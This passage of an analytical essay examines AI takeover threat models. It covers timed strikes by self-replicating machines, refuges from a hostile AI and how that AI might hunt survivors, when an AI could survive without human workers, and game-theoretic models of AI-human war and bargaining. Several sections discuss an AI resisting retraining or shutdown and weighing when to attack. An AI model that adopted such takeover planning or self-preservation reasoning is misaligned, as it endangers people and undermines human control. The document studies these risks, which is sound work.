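HIV is a partial precedent for machines spreading undetected, since it spread among people for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. But it infected only a small share of the population, and for most of that time people had no way of looking for an unknown virus. Machines that had reached everyone would be in every hospital sample and every electron microscope laboratory. If, for illustration, 10,000 laboratories each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing them in a given month, the chance that none did that month would be about 1 in 22,000. The true chance could be much higher, because the machines might look like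 ordinary dust or bacteria, and a laboratory that noticed something odd might not understand it.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* cites Freitas's conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The defences he gives as examples rely on nanotechnology about as advanced as the attacker's. If the AI alone had that technology, people might find the machines but be unable to stop them.

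Reliable triggering is the requirement with the least evidence behind it. Each machine would need to keep time or receive a signal wherever it was, including inside a body or a sealed room. Ordinary clocks and radios weigh vastly more than a picogram, and nobody has shown that anything so small could do either job reliably. Some living things act together on a schedule. Periodical cicadas emerge from the ground after 13 or 17 years, but over several weeks, and some come out years early.

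A thousand tonnes would contain 10^21 picogram machines, so some would certainly go wrong. Scattered failures might not matter, because a few faulty machines in a person's body could be harmless. Inherited faults would be more serious. If a machine developed a faulty timer with 30 doublings left, about a billion machines would inherit it, many of them probably in the same area. If they acted early, they might cause a cluster of unexplained deaths and give the warning that a timed strike is supposed to avoid.

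The requirements also conflict. If the AI waited longer, the machines would reach more people in isolated places, but laboratories would have more time to find the machines and more faults would build up.

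## Isolation, refuges and defences against a deliberate attack

A plague would probably miss some isolated communities, and the RAND team saw this as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. A timed strike with self-copying machines might miss some people too. Survivors would still have to feed themselves, raise children and avoid whatever killed everyone else. If the attacker was a hostile AI, they might also have to hide from it.

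A refuge is a place that could keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, say a refuge should be isolated and self-sufficient, and ideally have "surface independence", meaning that it could keep going even if nobody could live on the Earth's surface. Most proposed refuges lack at least one of these qualities.

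### Islands and closed borders

*The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared 20 island states on their location, population, resources and society. Australia came first, closely followed by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the rest well behind. The follow-up, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), combined 14 indices into a score between 0 and 1, which is not a probability of survival. Australia scored 0.71, New Zealand 0.64 and Iceland 0.58.

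The first ranking covered only states with more than 250,000 people. Wilson was looking for "an isolated, technologically-adept population that could repopulate the earth", according to Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020), though he thought smaller islands might well survive too. The ranking is therefore mainly about preserving a technological society. A few hundred people on an island with good soil and fishing could prevent extinction without preserving such a society.

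Even the best candidates for a refuge depend on trade. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, warn that New Zealand has a precarious energy supply and can't make some essential components. They think society could break down rapidly if these failed.

Closing borders kept the 1918 influenza pandemic out of some islands and military bases (Wilson, 2017). American Samoa, for instance, avoided the disease, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people.

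COVID-19 provided a much larger test. Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, studied excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) in 193 jurisdictions. In 2020 and 2021, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. The five places that openly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan) had slightly fewer deaths than expected.

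It's less clear how much of this was due to the borders. Among islands that closed completely, longer closures went with fewer deaths. But in the 19 islands with data on government corruption, the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for corruption. Well-governed islands may have had fewer deaths because they did many things better.

Geography also didn't guarantee isolation. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2022) gives estimates for January 2022 that work out to 58 infections per 100 people in Australia and 73 in Iceland, but fewer than 1 in New Zealand. Australia had relaxed its border rules the month before, and Iceland had never closed completely. China kept infections low for two years despite the world's longest land border. Willingness to stay closed seems to have mattered at least as much as being surrounded by sea, and a far deadlier disease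 would presumably make governments more willing.

However, Australia and New Zealand had several quarantine failures. They could respond with lockdowns because COVID-19 killed a small share of the people it infected and they knew what to test for. If a disease spread unnoticed and killed nearly everyone it infected, a single failure might be enough to destroy an isolated country. *Extinction of the human species* describes a "stealth" scenario in which most of humanity catches a disease before anyone has symptoms. Only places that happened to have no arrivals during that time would escape.

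### Submarines, polar stations and shelters

About a thousand people spend the winter in Antarctica, where many stations have no arrivals for months. But COVID-19 reached a Chilean base there in December 2020. The stations also can't grow enough food to feed their staff, who would have to leave once the stores ran out.

Submarines are better isolated. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, propose turning nuclear-powered submarines into refuges, because they make their own power, oxygen and fresh water. The number at sea is secret, but Turchin and Green guess between 35 and 70 at any moment.

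Food and maintenance are the main limits on how long a submarine could serve as a refuge. The longest a submarine is known to have stayed underwater is about three months. Turchin and Green calculate that replacing the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class submarine with supplies would provide an extra 1,416 tons, enough to last its crew of 155 for five years at 5 kilograms per person per day. They also think five years is about as long as a submarine could last without an overhaul in port. They put the chance that such refuges would save humanity at perhaps 1 to 10%, depending on the catastrophe.

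Underground shelters can hold more people and supplies, but rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth, so living deeper than about one kilometre is very hard. A settlement in space would be more isolated than any of these, but nobody has built one, and its residents would eventually need supplies from Earth.

### How few people could recover

Nobody knows the smallest number of people who could rebuild a lasting population. Turchin and Green cite genetic evidence that groups of around 70 people colonised Polynesia and the New World. They also mention the "50/500 rule" from ecology, under which a species needs about 50 breeding members to avoid severe inbreeding and about 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt over the long term. The rule doesn't count children or the elderly, so the total would have to be higher. Vermeer guessed that the minimum was a few thousand.

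The balance of the sexes matters as well. Geneticists use the formula

Ne = 4 × M × F / (M + F)

where M and F are the numbers of men and women who have children, and Ne is the size of an evenly balanced population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. A crew of 155 with only 10 women has an Ne of about 37, which is below even the lower threshold. With nearly equal numbers, it would be about 155.

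Survivors would need more than genetic diversity to rebuild a population. The first Polynesian settlers brought crops, animals and the skills to use them, whereas the survivors of a plague might be office workers hundreds of kilometres apart. Two hundred people in a farming village could therefore have better prospects than ten thousand scattered in pairs.

### Defences that work on any pathogen

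Vaccines and most drugs work only against particular diseases, and developing them takes time. Other defences work even if no one has identified the pathogen. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin suggests air filtering, ultraviolet light and continuous testing. People could also stockpile protective equipment and food.

Early detection gives people time to use the other defences. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or nasal swabs, instead of testing for known diseases. If infections kept doubling every three days, detecting a new disease when one person in 1,000 had caught it would give about 30 days' warning before everyone was infected. Detecting it when one person in ten had caught it would give about ten days. During COVID-19, sewage testing often showed a rise in infections some days before official case counts did, but the laboratories already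 knew which virus to look for.

Respirators reduce the amount of airborne material a person breathes in. The filter in an N95, a common close-fitting mask, must stop at least 95% of test particles. Air also leaks in around the edges, so US workplace rules assume that a well-fitted N95 cuts exposure only tenfold. They assume that a full-face respirator with suitable filters cuts it fiftyfold. People have to take either kind off to eat, which is a serious weakness if they live with someone infectious.

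Clean indoor air protects people who aren't wearing masks. HEPA filters catch at least 99.97% of particles of the size used to test them, but how well they protect a whole room depends on how often its air passes through them. Ultraviolet lamps have reduced airborne bacteria by more than 90% in room-sized test chambers.

Combining such measures could stop an epidemic. Suppose a disease with an R0 of 5 spreads only through indoor air, and cleaner air cuts transmission by three quarters. Each case would then lead to 1.25 others, and the final-size equation gives 37% of people infected instead of 99.3%. If respirators halved the remaining transmission, the disease would die out. These assumptions are optimistic. Nobody has tested these measures together on a whole population, and they would do much less against a disease that also spread through water, soil or animals.

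Food stockpiles let people stay apart for longer during an epidemic. By Turchin and Green's figures, 600 grams of dry rice a day provides 2,100 kilocalories, so a year's supply for one person would weigh 219 kilograms. Nobody could stay healthy on rice alone, though.

### When the attacker looks for survivors

Nearly all research on refuges assumes a hazard, such as a virus, that can't deliberately seek out the people it missed. Against such a hazard, many poor refuges are almost as good as one excellent one. If 100 communities each had an independent 10% chance of surviving, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 38,000.

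If a hostile AI had machines that could find and kill one isolated community, they could probably do the same to the next, so the communities' chances of survival would not be independent. The AI could also learn from its failures. If filters and closed borders defeated its first weapon, it could switch to another, such as armed drones, which air filters would not stop.

Some of the best refuges from disease would be poor hiding places. Australia and New Zealand rank highly partly because they have large, capable populations, which could fight back but would be impossible to hide. A polar station could neither hide nor fight back, since its location is on public maps and its staff would die if they left. According to Turchin and Green, the locations of Cold War bunkers are also public, and bunkers would be much easier to target than submarines.

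Submarines are better refuges, since navies design them to be hard to find. But the crew would have to come ashore within about five years, and an AI that didn't age could wait for them. Small groups in forests and mountains might be harder to find than any official refuge, but they would have few defences if a machine found them.

A simple model of a random search shows how much its duration matters. Suppose 10,000 groups are hiding, and each day the AI's machines search a random 1% of the places where they could be. The chance that a given group is still undiscovered after *t* days is about exp(−0.01*t*). About 260 groups would remain undiscovered after one year, seven after two years, and probably none after three. But if the machines couldn't search the places where 1% of the groups were hiding, those 100 groups would remain undiscovered however long the search lasted.

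An AI might not bother to search for survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the volunteer-run reference site AISafety.info, grants that remote groups might pose no threat as long as they didn't start rebuilding civilisation. The site still expects them to die if the AI kept control and cared nothing for people, because the AI's industry would eventually make the planet uninhabitable.

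Turchin and Green class a malicious superintelligence as "always overkill", a catastrophe too severe for any refuge to help. But they think submarines could survive a different AI disaster, in which a computer virus turns the world's robots against people. A crew could wait in a remote part of the ocean until the robots ran out of energy and factories and the attack ended.

### A damaged attacker

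Whether an AI could hunt down the survivors of its first attack depends mostly on what infrastructure it still has, not on how intelligent it is. The AI in *AI 2027* already has its own factories and drones when it attacks, so it can go after survivors. An AI that attacked while it still relied on people to run its power stations might kill billions and then lose the means to look for the rest.

Suppose the machines in the search model again start by covering 1% of the hiding places a day, but the AI can't repair them, so the area they cover each day halves every 90 days. In total, they would do only as much searching as undamaged machines do in about 130 days, and roughly 27% of the groups, or 2,700 out of 10,000, would never be found. Doubling the machines' initial search rate would still leave about 7%, or 740 groups, so an attacker in this position would gain more from being able to repair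 its machines than from starting with better ones.

If the AI stopped working altogether, the survivors would face an ordinary catastrophe, and the research on islands, food and population size would apply to them directly. An AI that kept control of one region would be more dangerous, because it could rebuild during the years when it might be unable to reach other continents. A refuge that lasted five years would be little help if the AI recovered in ten, so the survivors would need to find and disable the remaining machines before then, or recover fast enough to defend themselves.

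## Whether an AI could outlast the people who maintain its machines

An AI that attacked too early might fail to find the survivors, and it might also lose the people who maintain its machines. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues that for an AI starting from something like present society, "murdering all humans is suicide". The argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals. RAND's fourth requirement, as Vermeer described it in Scientific American, was that the AI could carry on without people.

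Electricity would probably fail first. Grid operators have to match supply to demand constantly, coal and gas stations need fuel, and crews have to repair lines after storms. With nobody at work, most grids would probably fail within days or weeks. Dams and solar panels could run for longer, so an AI that had prepared an isolated site might keep it powered for years, though its chips would be wearing out by then.

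### One chip and the people behind it

AI Impacts estimates that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI systems, lasts about five to seven years. Making a replacement depends on a large part of the world economy.

To make a typical data-centre GPU, a factory joins a processor to stacks of fast memory, most of which South Korean companies make. The processor probably comes from TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan, where a silicon wafer goes through about a thousand processing steps over several months. In the hardest steps, a lithography machine prints circuit patterns on the wafer with ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced of these machines. Each has roughly 100,000 parts, including mirrors from a single German company. The wafer is cut from a crystal that another company grows from very pure molten silicon in a crucible made of unusually pure quartz. Much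 of that quartz comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina.

Each of these companies also needs power, water, chemicals and spare parts, and all of their workers need food. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, but she knows of no detailed count. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, stresses in the same piece how widely the work is spread. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine, and somebody else has to climb telephone poles to replace cables.

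Much of the knowledge needed to make chips isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of engineers know things like which settings keep one particular machine from malfunctioning. Cotra replies that companies would train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a generally intelligent AI could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. A superintelligence would presumably learn faster than the people in Lee's scenario, but its existing chips would be failing while it learned.

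### Replacing people first

The usual reply to the suicide argument is that a patient AI would wait until machines had taken over all this work. AI Impacts accepts that it could, but points out that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills unless it first practised making chips and running a grid. People would notice this practice much more easily than hidden aims.

That is a good answer if the AI has to automate the economy in secret, but it may not have to. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. The AI could then practise openly, at its owners' expense. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the necessary abilities existed.

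In the same essay, from January 2026, Cotra forecasts that AIs able to multiply indefinitely without people might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Another part of the reply is that a self-sufficient AI would lose very little by losing people. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humans would only slow a superintelligence down. In chess, for example, a human working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. An AI with no people to feed or house would also have no use for farms, homes or most of what cities contain.

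Economic modelling supports most of this. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculates the makeup of an economy in which machines do all the work and output grows as fast as possible. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Consumer goods and services would almost disappear.

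In Binder's model, the share of motor vehicles more than triples, to 6.2%, which suggests that a robot economy would still move a lot of heavy goods by road. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a Forethought interview, Binder discusses why such an economy would have less reason than people do to build things to last. If an economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year, one of his estimates, a building that lasts five years provides about 95% of the value of one that lasts forever (1 − exp(−0.59 × 5) ≈ 0.95), because output in the distant future counts for so little. But the AI would not have to build the roads, ports and power lines that already exist, and it would probably use them for years before it could do without them.

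### Robots from ordinary factories

The most familiar way for an AI to become self-sufficient is to build enough robots to do the physical work it depends on. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes the complete version, in which robots mine and transport the raw materials and build and run the chip factories.

Robots are a long way from replacing the people who maintain an AI's machines. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 (*Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*, 2026). More than 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, and only 13% to manufacturing. The company's count for the first nine months was over 38,000, and factories and warehouses were still mostly running trials (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки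 гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026). Other counts are much higher. The head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000 in the first half of the year (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

Cotra thinks today's robots are limited mainly by their bad "brains", which better AI would fix. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying. Six years ago, he visited a company whose delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked and the company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't everywhere. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the relevant human abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years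 to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines how quickly factories could respond if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. It estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

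Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand, such as wartime tank production, and at what robot factories need. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gearboxes, and present supplies would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. Their estimates assume that human engineers and workers run everything, and mostly leave out robots that build robots.

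Binder studies that later stage. He uses the US government's tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with data on how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. From these, he calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system could reproduce itself if all output went into growth. With only one product, the formula would be

g = (1 − a − d) / k

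where *a* is the share of output used up as materials, *d* is the share that replaces worn-out equipment, and *k* is the equipment needed for each unit of yearly output. If *a* is 0.5, *d* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.7, for example, then *g* is about 0.57 a year, and output doubles every ln 2 / 0.57 ≈ 1.2 years.

Binder's full calculation also gives a doubling time of 1.2 years, assuming factories run around the clock except for realistic maintenance stops. This includes the cost of the robots and their computing, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he allows production methods to change and gets a doubling time of four to eight months. Earlier estimates that also assumed full automation, including Davidson and Hadshar (2025), are similar to his 1.2-year figure.

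These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a shorter account for general readers, estimates that reaching that mix from today's economy would take several years, because there are few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. The first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

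One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. Binder replied that chip production is a small share of the equipment a fast-growing economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more chip-making equipment. The reader doubted that more spending could quickly scale up such a complex industry, and Binder conceded that the problem might be hidden inside one of his larger categories. The reader's worry is reasonable, because an industry's share of output doesn't show how hard it is to do without. Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in the model, but the robots would stop without them.

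The model also assumes that AI can do all the work and doesn't estimate how likely that is. Someone who reposted the interview with Binder commented that his analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*).

An economy can also grow fast without being self-sufficient. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. The remaining 5% would do little to limit growth, but production would stop if an AI killed everyone who did it. Lee expects this kind of economy for a long time, with machines doing 95–99% of a job and a person carrying the parts over or fixing the robot when it breaks.

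### People as a temporary workforce

An AI could also wait until it had enough robots and use human workers in the meantime. It might not need to threaten anyone, because people who believed they had ordinary jobs would mine its copper and repair its power lines, as they do now.

In the coerced version, which comes after a takeover, Cotra and Lee imagine people wearing head cameras and taking instructions from an AI through earpieces. The AI would supply the expertise, so the workers wouldn't need training. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he thinks and hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra asks whether a few thousand people could be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions.

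The more people an AI needed to maintain its machines, the harder they would be to control. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with a relevant skill would be much harder than persuading a small, selected group. Cotra argues that an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people could probably find enough who were willing or easy to coerce. But fifty million workers in mines, ports and factories around the world could strike or sabotage the machines, especially if they realised that the AI meant to kill them once the robots were ready.

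An AI that kept some people alive to maintain its machines could kill most of humanity long before it could cause extinction. Fifty million people are about 0.6% of humanity, so an AI that needed only that many could kill more than 99% of people and keep its machines running. The workers would also need some farms, homes and doctors, which would add to the number. Extinction would still have to wait until robots could replace the last of these people.

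### Machines that grow

The last route is for an AI to build molecular or biological machines that reproduce, so that it would no longer need most of today's industry. It is uncertain whether such machines are feasible, but if they are, they could multiply far faster than factories. Cotra suggests that AIs might eventually run on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

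A comment on the essay *The Industrial Explosion* proposes an approach closer to existing biology, which is to grow a large mass of small, fast-breeding creatures and then merge them into big "biorobots." The commenter imagines that these could build ordinary mines and factories without depending on worldwide supply chains. A fruit fly population can double its total weight every one to three days, and metamorphosis turns one kind of body into another.

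At three days per doubling, ten doublings take a month. However, that leaves out the time it would take to invent the creatures, which nobody knows how to estimate. Lee thinks an AI might need decades to develop a technology this different, though he expects smart enough AIs would eventually manage it. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

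The biorobots would also need a great deal of food, which someone or something would have to grow. They would replace human workers, but the AI would still need chips unless it could run on living tissue. Its existing chips would keep failing until the biorobots had built a working chip factory.

### Two clocks

If an AI killed everyone before it was self-sufficient, its robots would have to multiply enough to run the whole supply chain before too many of its chips failed.

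Suppose the AI has a million robots and needs a billion. That thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. At one doubling a year, slightly faster than Binder's estimate of one every 1.2 years, the AI would need ten years. At one doubling a month, it would need ten months, but none of the estimates for ordinary factories comes close to that rate, so it would probably require machines that grow.

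Suppose also that 10% of the remaining chips fail each year and nobody makes new ones. After *t* years, the share still working is 0.9^t, which falls to half after

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6 years

The 10% is an assumption, and the real decline could be steeper. If every chip lasted exactly six years, in line with AI Impacts' figure, and their ages were evenly spread, half would have failed after three years and all after six.

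If each doubling takes *d* years and enough chips keep working for *L* years, the AI has to wait at least 10*d* − *L* years before it attacks. If the result is negative, it doesn't have to wait. The table gives this minimum wait, counted from the day the AI has a million robots.

| Time per doubling | Time to reach a billion robots | Wait if the AI needs 90% of its chips | Wait if it needs 50% | Wait if it needs 10% |
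| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 10 months | None | None | None |
| 6 months | 5 years | 4 years | None | None |
| 1 year | 10 years | 9 years | 3.4 years | None |
| 2 years | 20 years | 19 years | 13.4 years | None |

An AI that could manage with a tenth of its chips would have almost 22 years to rebuild. Managing with so few is plausible because many of today's chips serve human customers and would be free for other uses if those customers died. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay complained that it overlooked partial solutions to the AI's problems, and storing spare chips would be another partial solution. Unused chips should wear out more slowly, although a very large stockpile might attract attention.

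An AI may also need far fewer than a billion robots. A full-time worker does about 2,000 hours a year, while a robot could work nearly all of the year's 8,760 hours. Eleven or twelve million robots could replace 50 million full-time workers if they worked as well and rarely broke down. A stock of one million robots would reach that size in only about three and a half doublings.

These changes all shorten the wait, but it could be much longer if either of two assumptions in the model is wrong. The first is that the AI has secure electricity from the first day. The second is that the robots keep doubling at the same speed after everyone is dead, which requires them to be able to make every robot part already. If they still need gearboxes from a factory that people run, the doubling stops once the stock runs out. A million robots that can make everything they need are therefore far more dangerous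 to humanity than 100 million robots that still depend on human-run factories.

The model therefore gives an earliest date, not a forecast. If Denain and Rivière's surge in demand arrived at the end of 2027, a million capable robots might exist in 2030. If that number then doubled every year and the AI needed half the chips, killing everyone would be fatal to the AI until about 2034. If it needed all billion robots first, it would have to wait until about 2040. Each year of delay in useful robots makes both dates a year later, and Lee would expect a delay of decades.

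Cotra suggests a more direct measure of AI's dependence on people than counting robots. She would like researchers to map the whole process of making and running AI, work out how many people could die without affecting it, and track that number over time.

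## Fighting, bargaining or control in models of conflict between AI and humanity

An AI that still needs people, or could lose a fight against them, has to consider how they would respond to an attack. It might do better to make a deal with them, or to take control without killing many of them. Political scientists study a similar choice faced by countries, which settle most of their disputes without war.

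### Why both sides can gain from a deal

The standard model comes from a 1995 paper by the political scientist James Fearon. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) applies it to AIs with roughly human-level abilities. In the model, two sides want the same prize, such as the world's resources. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, but the fighting destroys part of it. If they agree on each side's chance of winning, they can divide the prize to match those odds and share what the war would have destroyed.

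Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.9, and a war would cost it 0.05 of the prize and cost humans 0.10. The two sides can then expect the following from fighting:

AI: 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85

Humans: 0.1 − 0.10 = 0

Any deal that gives the AI between 0.85 and 1.00 is better than war for both sides, except at the ends of the range, where one side only breaks even. The range is 0.15 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from war.

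Peace on these terms could still be very bad for people. They would get at most 0.15 of the prize and might get almost nothing, especially if the AI was better at bargaining. The model also treats humanity as one player, so it doesn't show how many people could live on humanity's share.

Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, expects advanced AIs to prefer a negotiated settlement because a war would usually leave them worse off, though he doesn't think this is guaranteed. He also thinks people might still be well off with as little as 0.01% of all resources. That could be true in a vastly larger future economy, but not in today's. Even at Bangladesh's density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, the present population would need about 4% of the world's land.

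The bargaining range shrinks as the AI gets stronger. If the AI had a 99.9% chance of winning and expected fighting to lose it the equivalent of 0.1% of what is at stake, it would accept no less than 99.8%, leaving people at most 0.2%. Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than people, because the model is of little use for understanding a conflict as unequal as one between a person and an anthill. A reader of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, his online introduction to the paper, thought this left out the main danger, having always pictured AI doom as something like a hurricane, which nobody can negotiate with.

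### Why the two sides might fight anyway

In Fearon's model, rational opponents may still fight if they have private information, can't trust each other's promises or can't divide the prize. Barnett sees no good reason to expect any of these problems between people and advanced AIs. Goldstein thinks the first two are especially likely.

Private information can prevent a deal by making the two sides disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose the AI knows it would win with probability 0.9, but people think the probability is 0.6. People then expect 0.4 − 0.10 = 0.30 from a war, and the AI expects 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. Neither will accept less than it expects from war, but these amounts add up to 1.15 and the prize is worth only 1. A deal is possible only if their estimates differ by no more than their combined losses from fighting, which are 0.15 here.

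Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AIs to differ widely in their estimates of who would win a war between them. Nobody knows how to estimate an AI's chance of winning from its test scores, and no such war has ever happened. People may also assume that AIs will always be obedient, and both sides have a reason to bluff.

An AI could show people what it can do, but it might lose its advantage by doing so. If it proved that it could break into a power grid, for example, engineers would try to fix the weakness it had used.

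Humanity and an AI would find it hard to divide something like an off switch, which either works or doesn't. They might still reach a deal if one side gave way on the switch in return for something else. No such trade would satisfy an AI that wanted every human dead as an end in itself.

### When the AI is growing stronger

A promise is hardest to trust when the side making it will soon be strong enough to break it. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year for two years, and the AI would win a war with probability 0.3 this year or 0.9 next year. A war this year would decide who gets the prize in both years. The costs are the same as before.

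If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.10 = 1.30. If they wait, the AI will demand at least 0.85 next year, which leaves them no more than 0.15. Even if the AI gave them the whole prize this year, they would get at most 1.15 in total, so they do better by attacking.

Both sides would prefer an enforceable deal to a fight. If people attack this year, the AI can expect only 0.3 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.55. It could offer them everything this year and 0.40 next year, which would give them 1.40 and leave 0.60 for itself. But next year it could get 0.85 by fighting, so it would no longer have a reason to accept 0.60. People can foresee this, so they attack this year.

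The AI can also foresee that people will attack. If striking first raised its chance of winning this year from 0.3 to 0.4, its expected payoff would rise from 0.55 to 0.75. It would prefer that neither side attacked this year, because its position would then be worth at least 0.85 by the end of the year, but it can't count on people to wait.

A large enough advantage from striking first can rule out a deal even if neither side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.95 if it struck first and 0.75 if people did. The AI then expects 0.90 of the prize from attacking first and people expect 0.15, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

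Israel acted on this kind of reasoning in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein cites a later argument by Fearon that rational opponents may be able to bargain through a gradual shift in power. Sudden shifts are more dangerous, and AIs sometimes gain abilities suddenly. Some deals would themselves shift power. For instance, an AI that agreed to an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and measuring them better.

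In practice, humanity might not strike first even when the model implies it should. People would have to agree that the AI was dangerous and act together, while many of them were making money from it. The AI could also hide its growing strength. People would then have no reason to attack, but they would reach the second year without having bargained for anything.

A war could also become deadlier than either side wanted. Countries often limit wars by respecting obvious lines, such as borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. Goldstein points out that AIs might have no civilians or cities, so people would have nothing comparable to spare in return. Some data centres are inside human cities, so attacking them could kill many people.

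### Whether legal rights could make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law makes this conflict more likely. AIs are property, so the company that owns one can switch it off or retrain it at any time. The company would have good reason to replace an AI that shared 40% of the company's goals with one that shared 80%. It would get most of the benefit, while anyone who might help the company could face the AI's retaliation.

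The table shows their model, with the AI's payoff first in each cell. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein use "attack" broadly, so a human attack could be retraining the AI, and an AI attack could be anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. The model therefore predicts a struggle for permanent control, which might or might not involve killing everyone.

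Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much, because it already expects people to switch it off. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only if people would gain enough from a one-sided attack to share with the AI. If they would gain 5,000, they could keep 3,500 and leave the AI 1,500, which is more than it would get by fighting. With only 3,999 to share, this wouldn't work, because people would want at least 3,000 and the AI at least 1,000.

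Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might, for example, invent a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but sometimes no number of trades would be enough. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 3 / 0.001 = 3,000. Peace beats a surprise attack only if the value falls by less than 0.06% from one trade to the next. An AI that feared replacement within a few years might discount future trades more steeply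 than that.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trust also remains a problem. Each side should do what it expects the other to do, whether that is trading or attacking. If long-term trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, for instance, it does better by attacking whenever it thinks people are more than 50% likely to attack. Giving the AI legal rights could help by signalling that people intend to keep the peace.

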